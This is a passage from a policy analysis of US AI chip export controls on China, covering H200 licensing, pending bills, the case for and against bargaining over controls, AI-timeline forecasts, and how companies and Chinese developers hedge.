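H200 licences would probably survive in some form, since the Senate version regulates weaker chips instead of banning them. The provisions described so far do not cover the Affiliates stay. Negotiators would therefore keep most of what they have traded since Busan. They would lose freedom over equipment, because the final Match Act requires companies to seek American permission to service restricted machines in China. Earlier drafts banned this servicing.

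Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government has criticised the bills since the Senate added them in July. If Trump signed the defence bill in late December, Beijing would have about two weeks, until 10 January, to decide whether to blame him for it.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would remove much of the legal doubt about the remote access rule, so if the bill becomes law, planners should lower their estimate of the chance that the rule loses in court.

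### Should Washington bargain over the controls at all?

Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as the limits on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" controls, such as the 2025 restrictions on design software, which are meant to be traded. The control on the H20 chip seemed to move from the first group to the second. In July 2025, three months after imposing the licence requirement, officials said for the first time that the requirement had always been a bargaining chip. Lutnick linked its removal to rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

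Opponents of bargaining argue that trading away one control makes the others look negotiable. If Beijing believes that enough pressure will remove any restriction, it has a reason to keep applying pressure. McGuire thought that China refused H20s to get better chips, and Washington did offer the better H200 a few months later. Washington has also asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business on the grounds that the restrictions are vital to everyone's security. Phillips-Robins warns that those governments may stop doing so if Washington sells the chips itself. Sales to China matter to companies such as ASML, which expects them to make up about 20 percent of this year's revenue.

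Buyers who expect to lose access will also buy early. China built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, and Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on such chips. A single year of open sales could have a similar effect. Three million H200s equal about 2.7 years of Chinese chip output at this year's rate, and they would keep working for years after Washington stopped allowing sales.

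Chips are awkward to bargain with because an American cutoff stops future shipments but leaves every delivered chip running. Factories use up gallium and rare earths, so a Chinese cutoff hurts once stocks run out, which may take only weeks. A provider of rented compute can end access within a day, so Washington would get more leverage that it can use repeatedly from renting out chips than from selling them.

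Supporters of bargaining can point to the pause in China's older minerals ban, which was a real gain from Busan. But the pause in its October rare-earth controls mostly undid recent damage, since China had imposed those controls in response to the Affiliates Rule. Phillips-Robins, who suggested trading H200 licences for concessions batch by batch, complained that Trump had announced the sales without getting anything in return. He and the opponents of bargaining therefore agree that the H200 decision was a poor trade, though for different reasons.

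The other argument for negotiable controls is that permanent ones lead customers to do without American suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. He sees the same pattern in Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

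The satellite case is a reasonable warning about customers outside China, but it applies less well to Huawei. Satellite makers in other countries could find the parts elsewhere, while Huawei lacks the best chipmaking tools and enough memory. Huawei's shipments also grew in a half-year when H200 sales were legal, so a ban on those sales can't explain the growth. Beijing's limits on purchases may explain more of it.

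Rhodium Group thinks that since October 2022 it has been too late to keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese companies now expect another crackdown, so they will keep paying for domestic alternatives unless Washington abolishes the controls entirely, which Rhodium considers unlikely. If that is right, both permanent and negotiable controls push China towards self-sufficiency. The difference is that negotiable controls let China buy more American chips in the meantime, while permanent ones give Huawei more customers.

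### How soon very capable AI arrives

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains that much of the disagreement is over a forecast about AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, wrote the brief for the new Trump administration in 2025.

If AI with large economic and military effects arrives within two or three years, China will still be short of chips, so its developers won't be able to run the best models on a large scale even if they copy them. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips, and the controls will have cost American companies sales and given China a stronger industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, favoured strict controls and thought such AI could come by 2026 or 2027. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubted the controls' long-run value. He would drop the limits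 on chips and tighten those on chipmaking tools.

The case for strict controls depends on how likely very capable AI is to arrive before China catches up. Suppose the controls bring a gain of 3 if it arrives before then and a loss of 1 if it arrives afterwards. They are worthwhile when the chance of early arrival is above 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25 percent. Two officials with the same values will disagree about the controls if one puts that chance at 15 percent and the other at 50.

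The value of a deal also depends on the AI forecast. A year of chip sales in return for a year of rare earths gives China compute at the worst time if very capable AI is expected in 2028, but allows time to open mines and magnet factories outside China if it is expected in 2040.

ICLE also raises a danger that grows over time. China's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories gives it a reason not to attack Taiwan. Controls that cut China off from those factories and push it to build its own weaken that reason. A table of ratios and sales omits this danger, which could outweigh everything in the table.

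### Hedges for companies

Nvidia hedges financially by planning for no Chinese revenue. It has also moved early on compliance, announcing on 30 November that neocloud customers outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits, according to Eastland. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

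In the regret table's terms, the software has low regret whether or not the Chip Security Act passes. If the act passes, Nvidia will have much of the system in place. If it fails, Nvidia will have spent some money and annoyed some customers, but it will have a better answer for investigators. Lobbying has been less robust. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing Banks's 2025 bill. That bill failed, but a year later his new one cleared the same stage with few changes.

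Cloud companies in Southeast Asia have fewer good options, and little is publicly known about what they have done. They can keep their Chinese customers below the remote access rule's threshold or serve only recommender systems. But Nvidia's sellers are reportedly stricter than the rule, so a company that stays under the legal limit could still lose its supplier. These companies also risk being added to the Entity List. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November.

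A Malaysian cloud company could instead supply the building and electricity while an American partner owned the chips. The House bill, as introduced, would have exempted chips outside countries of concern if a "trusted" American company kept ownership and control of them and placed no more than half of its computing power abroad. This arrangement would protect the Malaysian company from most licence decisions, but the American partner would get the more profitable part of the business.

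Chinese developers have hedged the longest. They bought chips before rules took effect, rented capacity in countries such as Malaysia and ordered H200s while supporting domestic suppliers. DeepSeek also got more from the weaker chips it could buy legally. Nvidia slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with American limits, so DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, according to ICLE.

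Software is the harder part. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent is less mature. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei is working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips. Huawei took the same approach with its phones, keeping them compatible with Android apps while developers rewrote the apps, then dropping Android in 2024. A Chinese company that could move its models cheaply between Nvidia and Huawei chips would lose much less if Washington stopped licences or Beijing stopped imports. The company would still face a shortage, because Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace the lost ones.
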